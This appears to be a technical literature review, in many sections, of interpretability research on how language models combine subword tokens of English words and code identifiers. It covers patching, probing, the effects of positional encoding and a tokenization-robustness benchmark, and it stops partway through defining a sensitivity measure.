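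Busigin and Pinter built more than 6,000 pairs of each kind. They then used activation patching, copying one internal vector from, for example, the run on "poor" into the run on "error" and measuring how far the result shifted towards "poor". The score is the share of the gap between the two runs that the copied vector closes. In one version of the test, patching raised similarity to the successful word from 0.44 to 0.69, compared with 0.91 in the successful run, so the vector closed (0.69 − 0.44) / (0.91 − 0.44), or 53%, of the gap.

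Canonicity requires a one-token version of each word for comparison, so the experiment excludes every word that the tokenizer normally splits. Busigin and Pinter say they could not test rare words, technical terms or proper names, and the same limit applies to most longer identifiers. Words that are normally split could be easier or harder to join than the words tested. The sequence "po" + "or" almost never appears in training, which should make it harder to join than a name that is always split. But "poor" appears very often as a single token, and the model has a well-developed representation of it, while it has none for a newly invented name.

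### What attention and the MLP each contribute

The two kinds of pair gave very different results.

| Shared piece | Gap closed by attention output | Gap closed by MLP output |
|---|---|---|
| Last ("poor" and "error") | 53% in layer 1 | 28% at most, in layer 2 |
| First ("folder" and "food") | 1% in layer 1 | 53% in layer 1 |

Busigin and Pinter count layers from zero, so layer 1 is the model's second layer. When the words share their last piece, copying anything from before layer 1 has no effect, because the last position has not yet received information from the first. This agrees with the attention measurements by Kaplan and colleagues, in which the extra attention to the first piece begins in layer 1.

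Layer 1 attention matters far more for split words than for ordinary neighbouring words. Busigin and Pinter ran the same test on pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat", which share a last word but need no joining. Copying the attention output closed 6.2% of the gap for these pairs, compared with 50.8% for split words on the same measure.

The copied vectors also changed the model's predictions. When failed runs received the layer 1 attention output from the successful run, the share that predicted the same next token as the intact successful word rose from 3.5% to 27.6%. An attention output from an unrelated word raised the share only to 3.9%. For the successful splits, the share was 60.4%.

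Three of the heads in layer 1 carry most of the attention signal. Head 27 alone closes 17% of the gap, and heads 24 and 28 together close 7%. All three together close 39%, more than the sum of these effects, so they reinforce each other. Their output at the last piece points only slightly towards the embedding of the whole word, with an average cosine similarity of 0.053, compared with −0.01 for the other heads. Busigin and Pinter describe this output as a nudge that the MLP then uses.

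The evidence that the MLP does the combining is less direct. In the pairs that share a first piece, the last pieces differ, so the MLP output copied from "folder" also contains information about "lder". This information alone could account for part of the 53%, with later layers doing the combining. The pairs that share a last piece avoid this problem, but in them the MLP's effect is smaller and spread over several layers.

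Busigin and Pinter also removed MLP outputs. Removing the layer 1 MLP's output at the last piece lowers the canonicity of successful splits from 0.95 to 0.78, and removing the layer 0 MLP's output has a similar effect. Beyond layer 3, removing any single MLP's output has almost no effect. The earliest MLPs are therefore necessary, but the experiments don't fully show whether they are needed to combine the pieces or to process the last one.

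These results seem to put joining much earlier than those of Kaplan and colleagues, who found that split words best matched the embedding table around layer 15 of the same model, but the two methods measure different things. Copying vectors between runs shows when the last position has enough information for the remaining layers to finish the word. The comparison with the embedding table succeeds only once the vector resembles the word's input embedding, which may happen later or never. Neither method shows whether information about the earlier pieces can still be read at the last position, where it may fade (token erasure).

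### Does the MLP look words up?

Kaplan and colleagues think of the MLPs as a memory for words. On this view, attention collects the pieces, the combination matches a stored pattern, and the MLP adds the vector for the complete word. When they compared MLP outputs with the embedding table, the correct word often appeared in those outputs a few layers before it appeared in the residual stream.

They also removed the MLP outputs that matched each word, which came from about 5% of layers per word. For words cut before a suffix, such as "eat" plus "ing", the share they could read from the last piece fell from 85% to 18%. Removing the same number of random MLP outputs had almost no effect. The test is partly circular, since they chose the outputs for containing the readable word.

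A test with country names avoids much of that problem by measuring what the model does with the word. Llama 2-7B named the right capital for 95% of intact country names and 88% of split ones. Removing random MLP outputs lowered its accuracy to 74%, and removing the outputs that matched the country lowered it to 41%.

Busigin and Pinter argue that the layer 1 MLP transforms its input continuously and does not retrieve a stored entry. They multiplied the MLP's output at the last piece by a factor between 0 and 4. Canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 at zero to 0.95 at the normal strength, then declined. They found no threshold at which the word suddenly appeared.

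This conclusion goes further than the scaling test supports, because the test only changes the strength of an output that the MLP has already computed. If the MLP had retrieved a stored word vector, adding 10%, 20% or 30% of that vector could also make the result gradually more similar to the word. The absence of a jump is still evidence against later layers treating the MLP's output as an on-off signal. A test for retrieval inside the MLP would need to vary its input gradually, for instance by blending the attention signals from "po" and "err", and check whether its output changes gradually or switches from one word to another.

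The two positions are also similar, because a soft lookup is hard to distinguish from a continuous transformation. Kaplan and colleagues call their lexicon "soft" because the model combines several vectors to represent a word and may retrieve the word in more than one layer.

The answer may also vary between models. In *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025) tested how well adding the vectors of a word's pieces approximates the vector of the whole word, using 3,432 English words and six models with seven to nine billion parameters. For each word, they fed two pieces to the model separately and added the resulting vectors. They then fitted a single rotation to align these sums with the whole-word vectors, and checked on new words whether the nearest whole-word vector was the correct word's.

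Adding the pieces' vectors worked well at all depths in Gemma 2 and Aya Expanse. It worked less well in the later layers of Falcon and Qwen 2.5, and in Llama 3 and 3.1 the match almost disappeared after the embedding layer. When the model received both pieces together, the match became strong in Llama's middle layers as well. Peng and colleagues suggest that Llama may rely more on memorized words. A simpler possibility is that the vector at the last piece already represents the whole word when the pieces arrive together, so the sum contains it too.

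The difference between a lookup and a general way of combining pieces matters most when an identifier is new. A lookup can help only with names, or parts of names, that were common in training, such as `toString`. A model with a general method could in principle apply it to `sortedLst` without ever having seen that name.

### Words with more than two pieces

Busigin and Pinter extended the experiment to words cut into up to six pieces. They used pairs of words that differ only in the first piece, such as "ant-ic-ipa-tion" and "part-ic-ipa-tion", and copied the whole residual stream at the last piece, one layer at a time. The copied vector closes 80% of the gap by layer 2 for two pieces, layer 5 for three and layer 6 for six. A third piece thus adds about three layers, while the next three together add about one.

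The distance between pieces matters as well as the length of the word. When three-piece words differ in the middle piece instead of the first, the copied vector closes 80% of the gap by layer 3, because information from the middle piece has a shorter distance to travel.

The middle pieces act as relays. The piece "ic" picks up information from "ant", and later positions can then read that information from either piece. To test this, Busigin and Pinter replaced the vector at a middle piece in a successful run with the vector at the same position in the failed run. Both runs have the same piece there, so the two vectors differ only in what they have picked up from the first piece. If canonicity at the last piece drops, the model was using the middle piece as a relay.

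Each middle position mattered for only two or three layers, and this range shifted about one layer deeper with each step along the word. Replacing all the middle vectors at once lowered canonicity by up to 9% in three-piece words and 21% in five-piece words. In five-piece words, this drop was 1.6 times the sum of the drops from replacing each vector separately. The middle positions can apparently substitute for one another as relays, which would help explain why extra pieces require so few extra layers.

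If identifiers work the same way, a model like Llama 2 would have most of what it needs at the "st" of `sortedLst` by about layer 5.

Early attention within a word also matters in newer models. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) fed models text split into single characters and counted how many of the text's usual tokens they could still find by comparing the models' internal vectors with the embedding table. On one set of multiple-choice questions, they recovered 97% of the tokens at the best layer in Gemma 2 9B, 70% in Llama 3.2 3B and 54% in Qwen 2.5 7B. They recovered fewer tokens when they blocked attention between characters of the same usual token in the first five layers. Blocking it from an early layer onwards also made the models answer far fewer questions correctly, while blocking it only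 in later layers did much less harm.

However, the recovery rate is a poor predictor of how much accuracy a model loses when it receives single characters. Qwen had the fewest recovered tokens but lost only 2.3 percentage points, whereas Llama lost 35.8. Qwen may represent the words in a form that does not resemble its embedding table. But within one model family, larger models recover more words in their early layers and lose less accuracy.

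### Spotting failures early

By layer 2 of Llama 2-7B, the vector at the last piece of a two-piece word already shows fairly reliably whether joining will succeed. Busigin and Pinter averaged the layer 2 vectors for two groups, the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity and the fifth with the lowest, and subtracted one average from the other. The resulting direction points from failure to success. Given one word from each group, it ranks the success higher 94% of the time.

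A direction fitted to words in Wikipedia sentences succeeds 97% of the time. A direction fitted to isolated words still succeeds 91% of the time on new words in Wikipedia sentences. The task is easier than it would be in practice because it excludes the middle 60% of splits.

Such a probe would be useful for code because, once fitted, it doesn't need a one-token version of the word, so one could apply it to the vector at "st" in `sortedLst`. But all the words used to develop the probe have one-token versions, even the words that Busigin and Pinter artificially split in the Wikipedia sentences. A low score for an identifier could therefore mean that the model failed to join its pieces, or only that the model represents names differently from dictionary words at that layer.

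### Positional encoding and depth

Joining depends on knowing which tokens are next to each other. Attention on its own compares the content of vectors and not their positions, so most models add positional information. Li (2026), in *Position Encoding in Transformers*, describes the main ways of doing this, three of which matter here:

- **Learned absolute positions:** the model adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding, as GPT-2 does.
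- **Rotary encoding:** each head rotates the two vectors it compares, by angles proportional to their positions. If the positions are m and n, the comparison becomes q · R(n − m)k, where q and k are the unrotated vectors and R is a rotation. Position then affects the match only through the distance n − m.
- **ALiBi:** each head subtracts a penalty from the match that grows with distance.

Busigin and Pinter repeated their experiments on twelve models from eight families. In all twelve, attention carried information to the last piece and MLPs built on it, but the number of layers varied with the encoding. The three right-hand columns give the first layer, counting from zero, at which the vector at the last piece closes 80% of the gap.

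| Model | Encoding | Layers in model | 2 pieces | 3 pieces | 4 pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | rotary | 28 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Llama 2-7B | rotary | 32 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | rotary | 26 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Pythia 410M | rotary | 24 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Pythia 1B | rotary | 16 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | rotary | 32 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| BLOOM 7B | ALiBi | 30 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | learned | 24 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
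| OPT 1.3B | learned | 24 | 7 | 10 | 11 |
| GPT-2 Large | learned | 36 | 7 | 13 | 15 |
| GPT-2 XL | learned | 48 | 7 | 14 | 17 |
| OPT 6.7B | learned | 32 | 10 | 13 | 14 |

Busigin and Pinter summarize the number of layers needed to join a word's pieces as 1 to 5 with rotary encoding and 5 to 10 with learned positions. For two-piece words, the rotary models in the table need only 1 to 3. The gap between the two groups widens for words with more pieces, and BLOOM moves from the edge of the learned-position group's range to the end that needs the most layers.

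Comparing twelve existing models can't establish that the encoding causes the difference. No one trained the same model twice with different encodings, three of the six rotary models are Pythias, and all five models with learned positions use GPT-2's tokenizer. The best comparison is between GPT-J and GPT-Neo, which share that tokenizer and their training data, although GPT-J uses rotary encoding and GPT-Neo uses learned positions. GPT-J needs 1 layer, while GPT-Neo needs 5. GPT-J is also more than four times as large, but size does not separate the rotary models from the learned-position models overall.

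The contrast also depends on measuring depth by layer number. For two-piece words, Pythia 1B reaches the threshold at layer 3 of 16 and GPT-2 XL at layer 7 of 48, so GPT-2 XL reaches it at a later layer but after a smaller fraction of its total depth.

Busigin and Pinter offer an untested explanation for the delay in GPT-2. They suggest that with rotary encoding, a head in layer 1 can pick out the preceding token directly, while a model with learned positions must first work out from two absolute positions that the tokens are neighbours. But Kamoda and colleagues examined the weights of the smallest GPT-2, which has learned positions, and found that its first attention layer already favours nearby tokens. That preference may be too imprecise to single out the preceding token, or the delay may have another cause.

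### What this predicts for code models

Many code models use rotary encoding. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) uses it in all three model sizes and reports significant gains from replacing the learned positions of the earlier StarCoderBase. DeepSeek-Coder and Code Llama also use rotary encoding, and StarCoder 2 follows them in its choice of a rotary setting. Stable Code 3B applies the rotation to only the first quarter of each head's dimensions, according to the *Stable Code Technical Report* (2024).

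IBM's Granite Code models encode position in different ways. *Granite Code Models* (2024) reports rotary encoding for the 3B model, a similar design for the 8B, and learned absolute positions for the 20B. The developers made the 34B model by joining two copies of the 20B, so it presumably has learned positions too.

If the English results carry over to code, StarCoder 2, Code Llama, DeepSeek-Coder, Stable Code and the two smaller Granite models should join most two-piece names within about five layers. This should hold for Stable Code even though it rotates only a quarter of each head, because GPT-J and the Pythia models do the same. Granite 20B should need roughly five to ten layers. These estimates are inferences from how the models encode position, not measurements. The Granite family would be good for testing them because its models are built for code and include both kinds of encoding.

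Some newer models fit neither group. *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (Dawes, Alonso and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift towards hybrids, which alternate between layers that mix mainly nearby tokens and layers that attend to the whole text without explicit positional encoding. Kimi K3 has this design.

Dawes and colleagues trained small hybrid models and found that the local layers make the vectors of neighbouring tokens more alike, which lets the global layers favour recent tokens. The pieces of an identifier are always neighbours, so the local layers could plausibly join them early, but Busigin and Pinter did not test any hybrid models.

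## What has been found inside models as they read identifiers and keywords?

Nobody appears to have published a patching or probing experiment that tests how a code model joins the pieces of a split identifier. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (Vasson, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) summarizes nearly forty earlier studies of how language models handle code, and none of the summaries mentions this joining. The existing experiments address other questions, such as which type a variable has or which programming language a neuron responds to. Some used one-letter names, and others averaged over the pieces of longer ones. These experiments are still relevant to joining because some of the mechanisms they describe would work poorly on split names unless the model had joined the pieces first.

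### How identifiers differ from English test words

Few identifiers have the one-token version that Busigin and Pinter needed for their comparisons, and most that do are very common, such as `toString`. A test limited to these would leave out the identifiers for which joining tokens matters most.

Many identifiers are also new to the model. Unlike "poor", a name like `mergedInvoiceLst` may have no existing representation, so the model would have to build one from the name's parts.

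How hard it is to reassemble an identifier depends on where the tokenizer splits it. If it splits `userName` into "user" and "Name", both pieces are meaningful, and the meaning of the whole name follows fairly directly. The pieces "L" and "st" don't suggest "list", so the model must have learned that programmers abbreviate it as "Lst". `sortedLst` requires both an arbitrary join, inside "Lst", and a meaningful one, between "sorted" and "Lst". Tokenizers split some English words arbitrarily too, but those pieces usually form a word the model has learned, whereas an abbreviation that one programmer recently made up may not match anything it has learned.

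There is a little evidence on arbitrary strings, though not from code. *SubTokenTest* (2026) reports linear probes on Qwen 2.5 7B that predict how often each character occurs in a string from the vector at its last token. The strings included ordinary words, misspelled words and random letters. For every type of string, the probes did much better than probes trained on shuffled data, which had an F1 score of about 0.16. The probes trained on real data did poorly on the embedding layer, before any attention. The last position therefore collects some information about spelling even when the string is not a word. Letter counts are far from a representation of a name, since `row_col` and `col_row` have the same counts.

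A more basic difference is that a variable gets many of its properties from the program. `total` can hold a number in one function and text in the next, and joining the pieces of the name would not reveal which. A model might also track a variable's type without ever forming a single representation of its name. Most published experiments measure the information a model holds about the variable, which is easy to confuse with how it processes the name.

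### Changing one word in a name

The closest patching experiment changes a name or comment and traces the effect through the model. In *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) wrote 45 sets of three short Python programs. Each set has one version in which the code does what its names and comments suggest, one with a misleading name or comment (such as "odd" instead of "even"), and one with altered code. Four models with seven or eight billion parameters, including Code Llama, had to predict each program's output and write tests for it. All four often gave answers that fit the misleading name or comment.

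Abdelsalam and colleagues then copied residual-stream vectors from one version to another, one position and one layer at a time. In early layers, copying had the most effect at the altered word or code. In the middle layers the effect came from a few other tokens, and in the late layers it came from the end of the prompt.

Before the first layer, the two versions differ only at the altered tokens, so a patch there necessarily carries the whole difference. The early effect is therefore not a sign of joining. If the altered word were the "even" in `count_even_items`, evidence of joining would be a layer at which the effect moves from "even" to "items", the last piece of the name. Abdelsalam and colleagues did not set out to measure this, but their materials would suit such a test. They allowed names of more than one token, and they chose changes that keep the number of tokens the same in all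 four models, so the remaining tokens line up between versions.

Li and colleagues also rewrite names, but they compare the model's answers, which is a separate matter from how its layers handle the pieces.

### Which names end up close together

A different approach is to collect the vectors for thousands of names and see which are similar. Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models*, call their version Code Concept Analysis. They

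1. parsed programs from CodeNet, a public collection, into grammar tokens;
2. took one vector per grammar token from each layer of a model;
3. sorted each layer's vectors into 350 clusters, so that similar vectors fall together;
4. checked whether the members of a cluster share a spelling pattern or a grammatical role.

They did this for CodeBERT and UniXcoder, two small models, and for DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, a larger left-to-right model. The table gives the percentage of layer 12 clusters that match each spelling pattern, using a threshold of 80%.

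| Pattern | CodeBERT | UniXcoder | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same beginning | 32.9 | 10.6 | 26.0 |
| Same ending | 30.6 | 9.1 | 20.6 |
| Shared string of more than three characters | 21.7 | 2.6 | 8.0 |
| camelCase | 4.0 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| PascalCase (capital first letter) | 8.3 | 3.4 | 8.6 |

Spelling patterns were strongest in the lower layers and persisted into the deeper ones, where they increasingly overlapped with grammatical roles. Some clusters had little to do with spelling, such as one containing the mathematical functions `abs`, `max`, `floor` and `pow`.

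Tokenization can often explain the spelling clusters. One cluster contains `tab1`, `sum1` and `ans1`. Most tokenizers cut a name where letters meet digits, so all three names probably end in the same token, "1". Their vectors would then be similar even if the model had not joined the tokens of each name. Sharma and colleagues say that such patterns are often artefacts of tokenization.

Their names include both single tokens and split ones, and each split name contributes one vector. They don't say how they obtain it, which matters a good deal here. If they average the pieces, any two names with a shared piece will look alike automatically. If they take the last piece, the clusters with a shared beginning become more interesting, at least in DeepSeek's model, because information about the beginning would have had to travel to the end. (CodeBERT reads in both directions, so its last piece has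 no special status.)

Renaming the identifiers changed the clusters moderately. Sharma and colleagues matched each old cluster with a new one and measured their overlap as the number of tokens in both divided by the number in either. The average overlap was 0.68 after renaming and 0.67 after changing letter case, compared with 0.53 after shuffling the order of statements. By this measure, the surrounding code affects the vectors at least as much as the spelling of the names does. Another renaming test gave exactly 1.00, which suggests that it changed little or nothing in the input.

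### Merging the pieces by force

If a model can work with a single vector per name, one could impose that directly. Saad, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tried this on six code models, including CodeBERT and CodeT5, in *On the Effect of Token Merging on Pre-trained Models for Code*. They wanted to reduce computation. They cite an estimate that identifiers make up about 70% of source code, and on a collection of C and C++ programs, the models' tokenizers produced sequences about twice as long as a grammar-based tokenizer did.

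They replaced the vectors x_j of a name's pieces with one vector, using either a plain average or a weighted one:

```
merged vector = Σ α_j x_j,   where α_j = exp(w · x_j) / Σ_k exp(w · x_k)
```

The model learns w during fine-tuning, so it can give more weight to some pieces than to others. The merge can happen before the first layer or after a later one.

Merging reduced computation by 1% to 19%, and the models lost little accuracy. The largest loss was 1.82 points of F1 on vulnerability detection, while translation between programming languages improved by 2.47 points on CodeBLEU, a measure of similarity to a reference translation. This experiment, designed around multi-token names, suggests that a model can work usefully with one vector per name. It does not show that models produce such a vector on their own, because Saad and colleagues did the merging and fine-tuned the models for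 it.

A plain average is also a poor substitute for real joining. Write e for a piece's embedding and p for a position vector, and suppose that the tokenizer cuts `row_col` into "row", "_" and "col", and `col_row` into the same pieces in reverse. Averaged before the first layer, the two names become:

```
row_col:  (e_row + p_1 + e__ + p_2 + e_col + p_3) / 3
col_row:  (e_col + p_1 + e__ + p_2 + e_row + p_3) / 3
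```

These are equal, so no later layer could tell the names apart. A vulnerability classifier may rarely need to distinguish them, but a model that writes code has to pick the right name.

### An early negative result

In *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn*, the first detailed look at how models relate names to the rest of a program, Anand, Verma and colleagues (2024) studied models with 110 million to 3.7 billion parameters on 3,000 pieces of Python code. They concluded that the models link identifiers with other identifiers, and keywords with brackets and operators, but mostly fail to link keywords and other syntax with identifiers.

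One study counted two tokens as linked by an attention head if the attention between them exceeded 0.05, then compared each head's links with the program's structure. Earlier studies had used a threshold of 0.3, which discards more than 99.5% of the attention values. The best heads covered at most about 40% of the grammatical relations and 55% of the data-flow relations, which record where a variable's value comes from. The mismatch per token grew by a factor of 1.5 to 2 when the comparison included relations between syntax and identifiers.

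Anand and colleagues also tested the models' vectors, using a probe to predict how far apart a keyword and an identifier are in the syntax tree. In a function header, for example, the keyword `def` is two steps from the function's name, three from a parameter and four from a parameter with a default value. On the last layer of GraphCodeBERT, a relative of CodeBERT, the probe was correct for 79% of pairs two steps apart but only 49% of pairs six steps apart. For related pairs of identifiers, the same method identified the data flow more than 90% of the time.

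Many of the ordinary names in these programs were split, and Anand and colleagues averaged the attention and the vectors over the pieces. They expected this to cause only minor discrepancies, but it could hide the links that joining the pieces would produce. Take the line `if sortedLst:` and suppose the model has gathered the whole name at "st". The colon might then give 0.12 of its attention to "st" and none to "sorted" or "L". The average is 0.04, below the threshold, so the link doesn't count. If the variable were called `x`, a single token, the same attention would count.

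Averaging can't explain the whole result, because it also affects links between two identifiers, and the models did better on those. Still, Anand and colleagues may have underestimated how well their models connect long names with the surrounding syntax.

### How a name finds its type

A year later, in *Beyond Syntax*, North, Atapour-Abarghouei and Bencomo found attention heads that specialize in one such link. They searched three general models for heads that always attend most strongly from a variable's name to the token for its type. In tests on generated Python, Java and Go programs, each model had heads that did this in all three languages. The variables in their examples are called `x`, `y` and `z`, so each name is a single token.

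This contradicts the earlier result less than it may seem to, because Anand and colleagues judged each layer by the head that best matched the program's overall structure. A head that only connects names with their types would cover little of that structure and score badly.

North and colleagues then trained classifiers to read the type from the residual stream at the variable's name. A classifier trained on one language also worked on the others, with 72% to 100% accuracy, so the models seem to represent types similarly across languages. Switching off the heads removed much of the type information. The table shows accuracy before and after switching them off, for classifiers tested on the language they were trained on.

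| Model | Python | Java | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.00 → 0.55 | 1.00 → 0.85 | 1.00 → 0.40 |
| GPT-J 6B | 1.00 → 0.30 | 1.00 → 0.95 | 1.00 → 0.85 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 1.00 → 0.44 | 1.00 → 0.98 | 1.00 → 0.91 |

Python is the worst affected language in two of the three models. North and colleagues suggest investigating whether models translate other languages into something like Python internally. Java might be less affected for a simpler reason, which is that its type comes right before the name (`int x`), where other heads could easily pick it up. That would not explain Go, where the type comes after the name.

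In Go's `var x int`, the model reads `x` before `int`, so only a later mention of `x` can receive the type. To find the right `int` among several, the head needs information about which variable each one belongs to.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) traces how a model can solve this problem. The model has mostly zero weights, which makes its connections easier to follow. A variable called `current` starts out as either a set or an empty string, and the model must later recall which. It appears to do so in two steps:

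1. A head in layer 4 copies the embedding of "current" to the token that holds the starting value, `set()` or `""`.
2. When the variable comes up again, a head in layer 6 uses the embedding of "current" to find that token, and copies the information about the value to the current position.

The lookup works because `current` has one embedding and the test used that name every time. It would be harder with names that are split into pieces. If a program contains both `sortedLst` and `mergedLst`, the last piece of each may be "st", and a head that matched only the embedding of that piece would match both names. To distinguish them, the head would need a vector at "st" that already represents the whole name, or other heads would have to match the earlier pieces separately.

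A direct experiment on code could use two variables, one a set and the other a string, whose names differ only in their first piece. If the model recalls each variable's type correctly, patching the vector at the last piece of one name into the same position in the other would show whether the model relies on a joined representation of the pieces.

### What a variable is for

A variable's role is the job it does in the program, and is often harder to spot than its type. Vasson and colleagues use eleven roles from the psychology of programming. For example, a "stepper" moves through predictable values, like a loop counter, a "gatherer" accumulates contributions, like a running total, and a "most-wanted holder" keeps the best value found so far. Vasson and colleagues used automatic rules to label the variables in 126,926 program files and trained linear probes on five models with between 2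 and 12 billion parameters.

Given a variable that has a role and a similar one that lacks it, the probes ranked the right one higher about 91% of the time. To check whether they respond to the behaviour that defines a role, Vasson and colleagues made small edits that remove it. Changing `total += result` to `total = result`, for example, turns a gatherer into a variable that only holds the latest value. They scored 1,698 pairs of original and edited programs as follows:

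```
paired accuracy = share of pairs where the original scores higher + ½ × share of ties
```

The result depends heavily on where the probe reads. The ranges below cover the five models, each at a layer about halfway through.

| Position of the vector | Paired accuracy |
|---|---|
| The variable's name in the statement | 0.495–0.594 |
| The end of the statement | 0.790–0.915 |
| An extra mention of the name, inserted afterwards | 0.856–0.920 |

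The scores in the top row are low because the relevant code comes after the name, so they aren't evidence that models represent names badly. The original and edited lines are identical up to and including `total`, and a left-to-right model can't look ahead, so it produces the same vector at `total` for both. The two scores tie, and a tie counts as half, so such a pair contributes 0.5 however well the model has read the name. The models that exceed 0.5 presumably benefit from edits that change something before the name, such as the condition that controls an assignment.

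A model has the full spelling of a name by its last piece, whereas a variable's role can depend on code that comes later. In one program that Vasson and colleagues print, the line `peak_memory_usage = max(mem_usage, peak_memory_usage)` makes `peak_memory_usage` a most-wanted holder. At the last piece of the name on the left, the model has the complete name but has not yet reached `max`. An experiment on joining should therefore test whether the vector at the last piece carries information about the earlier pieces. The low figures for roles give no reason to expect that experiment to fail.

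The higher figures warrant some caution too, because a simple classifier given only the characters of the preceding code reached 0.750 on the edited pairs, compared with 0.813 to 0.877 for the probes, averaged over four layers. The probes were also better at comparing programs than at classifying one alone. With a fixed cut-off, they still assigned the role to 68–71% of the variables that had just lost it.

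The names in this study come from real code, and many must take several tokens, but Vasson and colleagues report no separate results for split names. In the test closest to the question of arbitrary spellings, they replaced 100 pairs of variable names per role with neutral names generated from a hash, which a tokenizer would probably cut into several meaningless pieces. The probes' ability to rank the variables fell by only 0.6 to 1.7 percentage points, while a classifier that saw only the name dropped to chance. Models can therefore track what a variable does without a helpful name. The test does not show that they joined the pieces of the neutral name, because the probe read a vector from just after the statement that reveals the role.

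### Features labelled "CamelCase"

Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing the features that sparse autoencoders find, lists a feature in layer 11 of Llama 3.1 8B with two labels, each written by a different language model. One label describes the feature as responding to class, method and variable names in CamelCase, and the other describes it as responding to "code". The CamelCase label seems like direct evidence, but the page shows no example texts to check either label against. Neuronpedia also lists a layer 2 feature for "identifiers and values related to programming", again with a machine-written label and no examples.

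Vasson and colleagues show that such labels can be imprecise. A feature in Gemma 3 4B labeled "loop variables and iterators" responds to the `i` in a loop, but also to ordinary prose about "the i'th color". Single features were also much worse than probes on the full vector at identifying roles, ranking the right variable higher only 72–78% of the time.

Even if the CamelCase label is accurate, the feature might not depend on joining the pieces of a name. A model could detect the pattern in `sortedLst` from a capitalized piece following a lower-case piece without a space, without representing the name as a whole. A feature that is active at the "st" of `sortedLst` but not at the "st" of other names, much like the "Trending" neuron in English, would be better evidence of joining.

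### Keywords and language-specific neurons

Keywords are easier to study because most are single tokens. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (Kargaran, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies Code Llama 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which both have 32 layers. It uses only the keywords and built-in names from 22 programming languages that the models' tokenizers leave whole.

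In one experiment, Kargaran and colleagues recorded the ten most likely tokens at every layer while models translated programs from one language to another. They used the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to a vector from an earlier layer to show what the model would predict if it stopped there. Keywords had almost no probability in the first half of the layers. From about layer 15, the probability of both keywords and English words rose sharply, and for a while both were more likely than the correct next token. When Code Llama translated a Java loop into Rust, words such as "range" and "until" appeared in the middle layers, though neither is a keyword in Java or Rust.

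This finding is more about writing code than reading it. The logit lens shows what the model is about to produce, so a "range" in layer 20 is little evidence of how the model represents a `range` it has just read. The early layers may also process keywords even though none appear there, because early vectors are often not yet in a form that the output step can decode.

Their study of single neurons is more relevant to early layers. Kargaran and colleagues ran the models on up to 50,000 files in each of eleven programming languages, plus English Wikipedia. For every neuron in the MLPs, they measured how often it was active in each language, rescaled these rates to add up to one, and calculated the entropy:

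```
H = − Σ p_z log p_z     (p_z = the neuron's rescaled activity in language z)
```

A neuron equally active in all twelve languages has an entropy of log 12, or about 2.5. One that is active on 60% of Python tokens and 2% of tokens in each of the other languages has an entropy of about 1.2. The neurons with the lowest entropy count as language-specific if they are active often enough in at least one language.

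Most of these neurons were in layers 0 to 4, with a smaller group in layers 18 to 22. Neurons specific to one programming language were mainly in the last three layers, where the model has to produce the right syntax, while the early ones tend to be shared between languages. This is consistent with the early neurons that Elhage and colleagues found for "<" in different kinds of text. The early neurons that distinguish languages are at roughly the depth where Llama 2 joins the pieces of English words.

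The role of the early neurons is less clear. They could recognize the language from context, or just respond to tokens that are common in a few languages, such as `def`. The files contain split names as well as whole ones, so some neurons might respond to typical combinations of pieces, but Kargaran and colleagues did not look for this.

Switching off a language's neurons in Llama 3.1 usually harmed predictions in that language more than in the others, although the difference was small for Java and C#. In Code Llama, only switching off the English neurons had a clearly selective effect. Kargaran and colleagues suspect that Code Llama's heavy training on code made its neurons more widely shared among languages.

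Other methods also find a mixture of shared and language-specific components. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) selects neurons by how strongly they respond and how much they affect the model's error. It reports some neurons specific to individual languages, others that matter for code in general, and middle layers that represent concepts independently of the language. Sharma and colleagues found a cluster that contains both JavaScript's `function` and Python's `def`, so models can group keywords by what they do even when their spellings differ. However, their method excludes very frequent tokens such as `int`, and probably the most common keywords too.

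Keywords that tokenizers split, such as C++'s `static_cast` and `co_await`, would make good test cases for joining. They have fixed meanings and always appear in the same form, so a model has many chances to memorize them, and researchers could compare them with invented names built from similar pieces. Kargaran and colleagues' single-token filter excludes these split keywords.

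## Do differently split versions of the same code end up with the same representation?

As far as anyone has measured, differently split versions of the same code end up with representations that are only partly the same. The vectors for two versions become more alike in a model's middle layers, but nobody has shown how much of that similarity is specific to the code. Models also still solve some problems in one version and fail them in the other. The main evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who built TokDrift to rewrite programs in ways that change their tokens but not what they do.

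### Rewriting programs without changing what they do

TokDrift has 24 rewrite rules. Li and colleagues applied one rule at a time, wherever it fit in a program. Six rules change the style of names. Three turn Java's camelCase names into snake_case, PascalCase or SCREAMING_CASE, and three turn Python's snake_case names into the other styles. The words in a name stay the same, but the tokenizer can split it into more or fewer tokens. `triangle_area` goes from two tokens to three ("TRI", "ANGLE" and "_AREA") when it becomes `TRIANGLE_AREA`. `input_clipboard` goes from three tokens to two when it becomes `inputClipboard`, because the vocabulary contains "Clipboard" but not "_clipboard".

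The other eighteen rules insert a space next to operators, which here include brackets, full stops and semicolons. Sixteen of them each target one common combination, such as `()`, which becomes `( )`. The last two are much broader. One puts a space between every operator and a name that follows it, and the other also separates neighbouring operators.

Li and colleagues gave the original and rewritten programs to nine instruction-tuned models: small, medium and large versions of Llama 3, Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder. The eight benchmarks contain 1,546 problems in Java and Python. Depending on the benchmark, the model has to fix a bug, translate a program into the other language, or describe a program in words and then write it again from that description. They used tests to check whether the resulting code worked.

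The main measure is sensitivity:

```
sensitivity = samples whose correctness flips / samples that the rule changes
```

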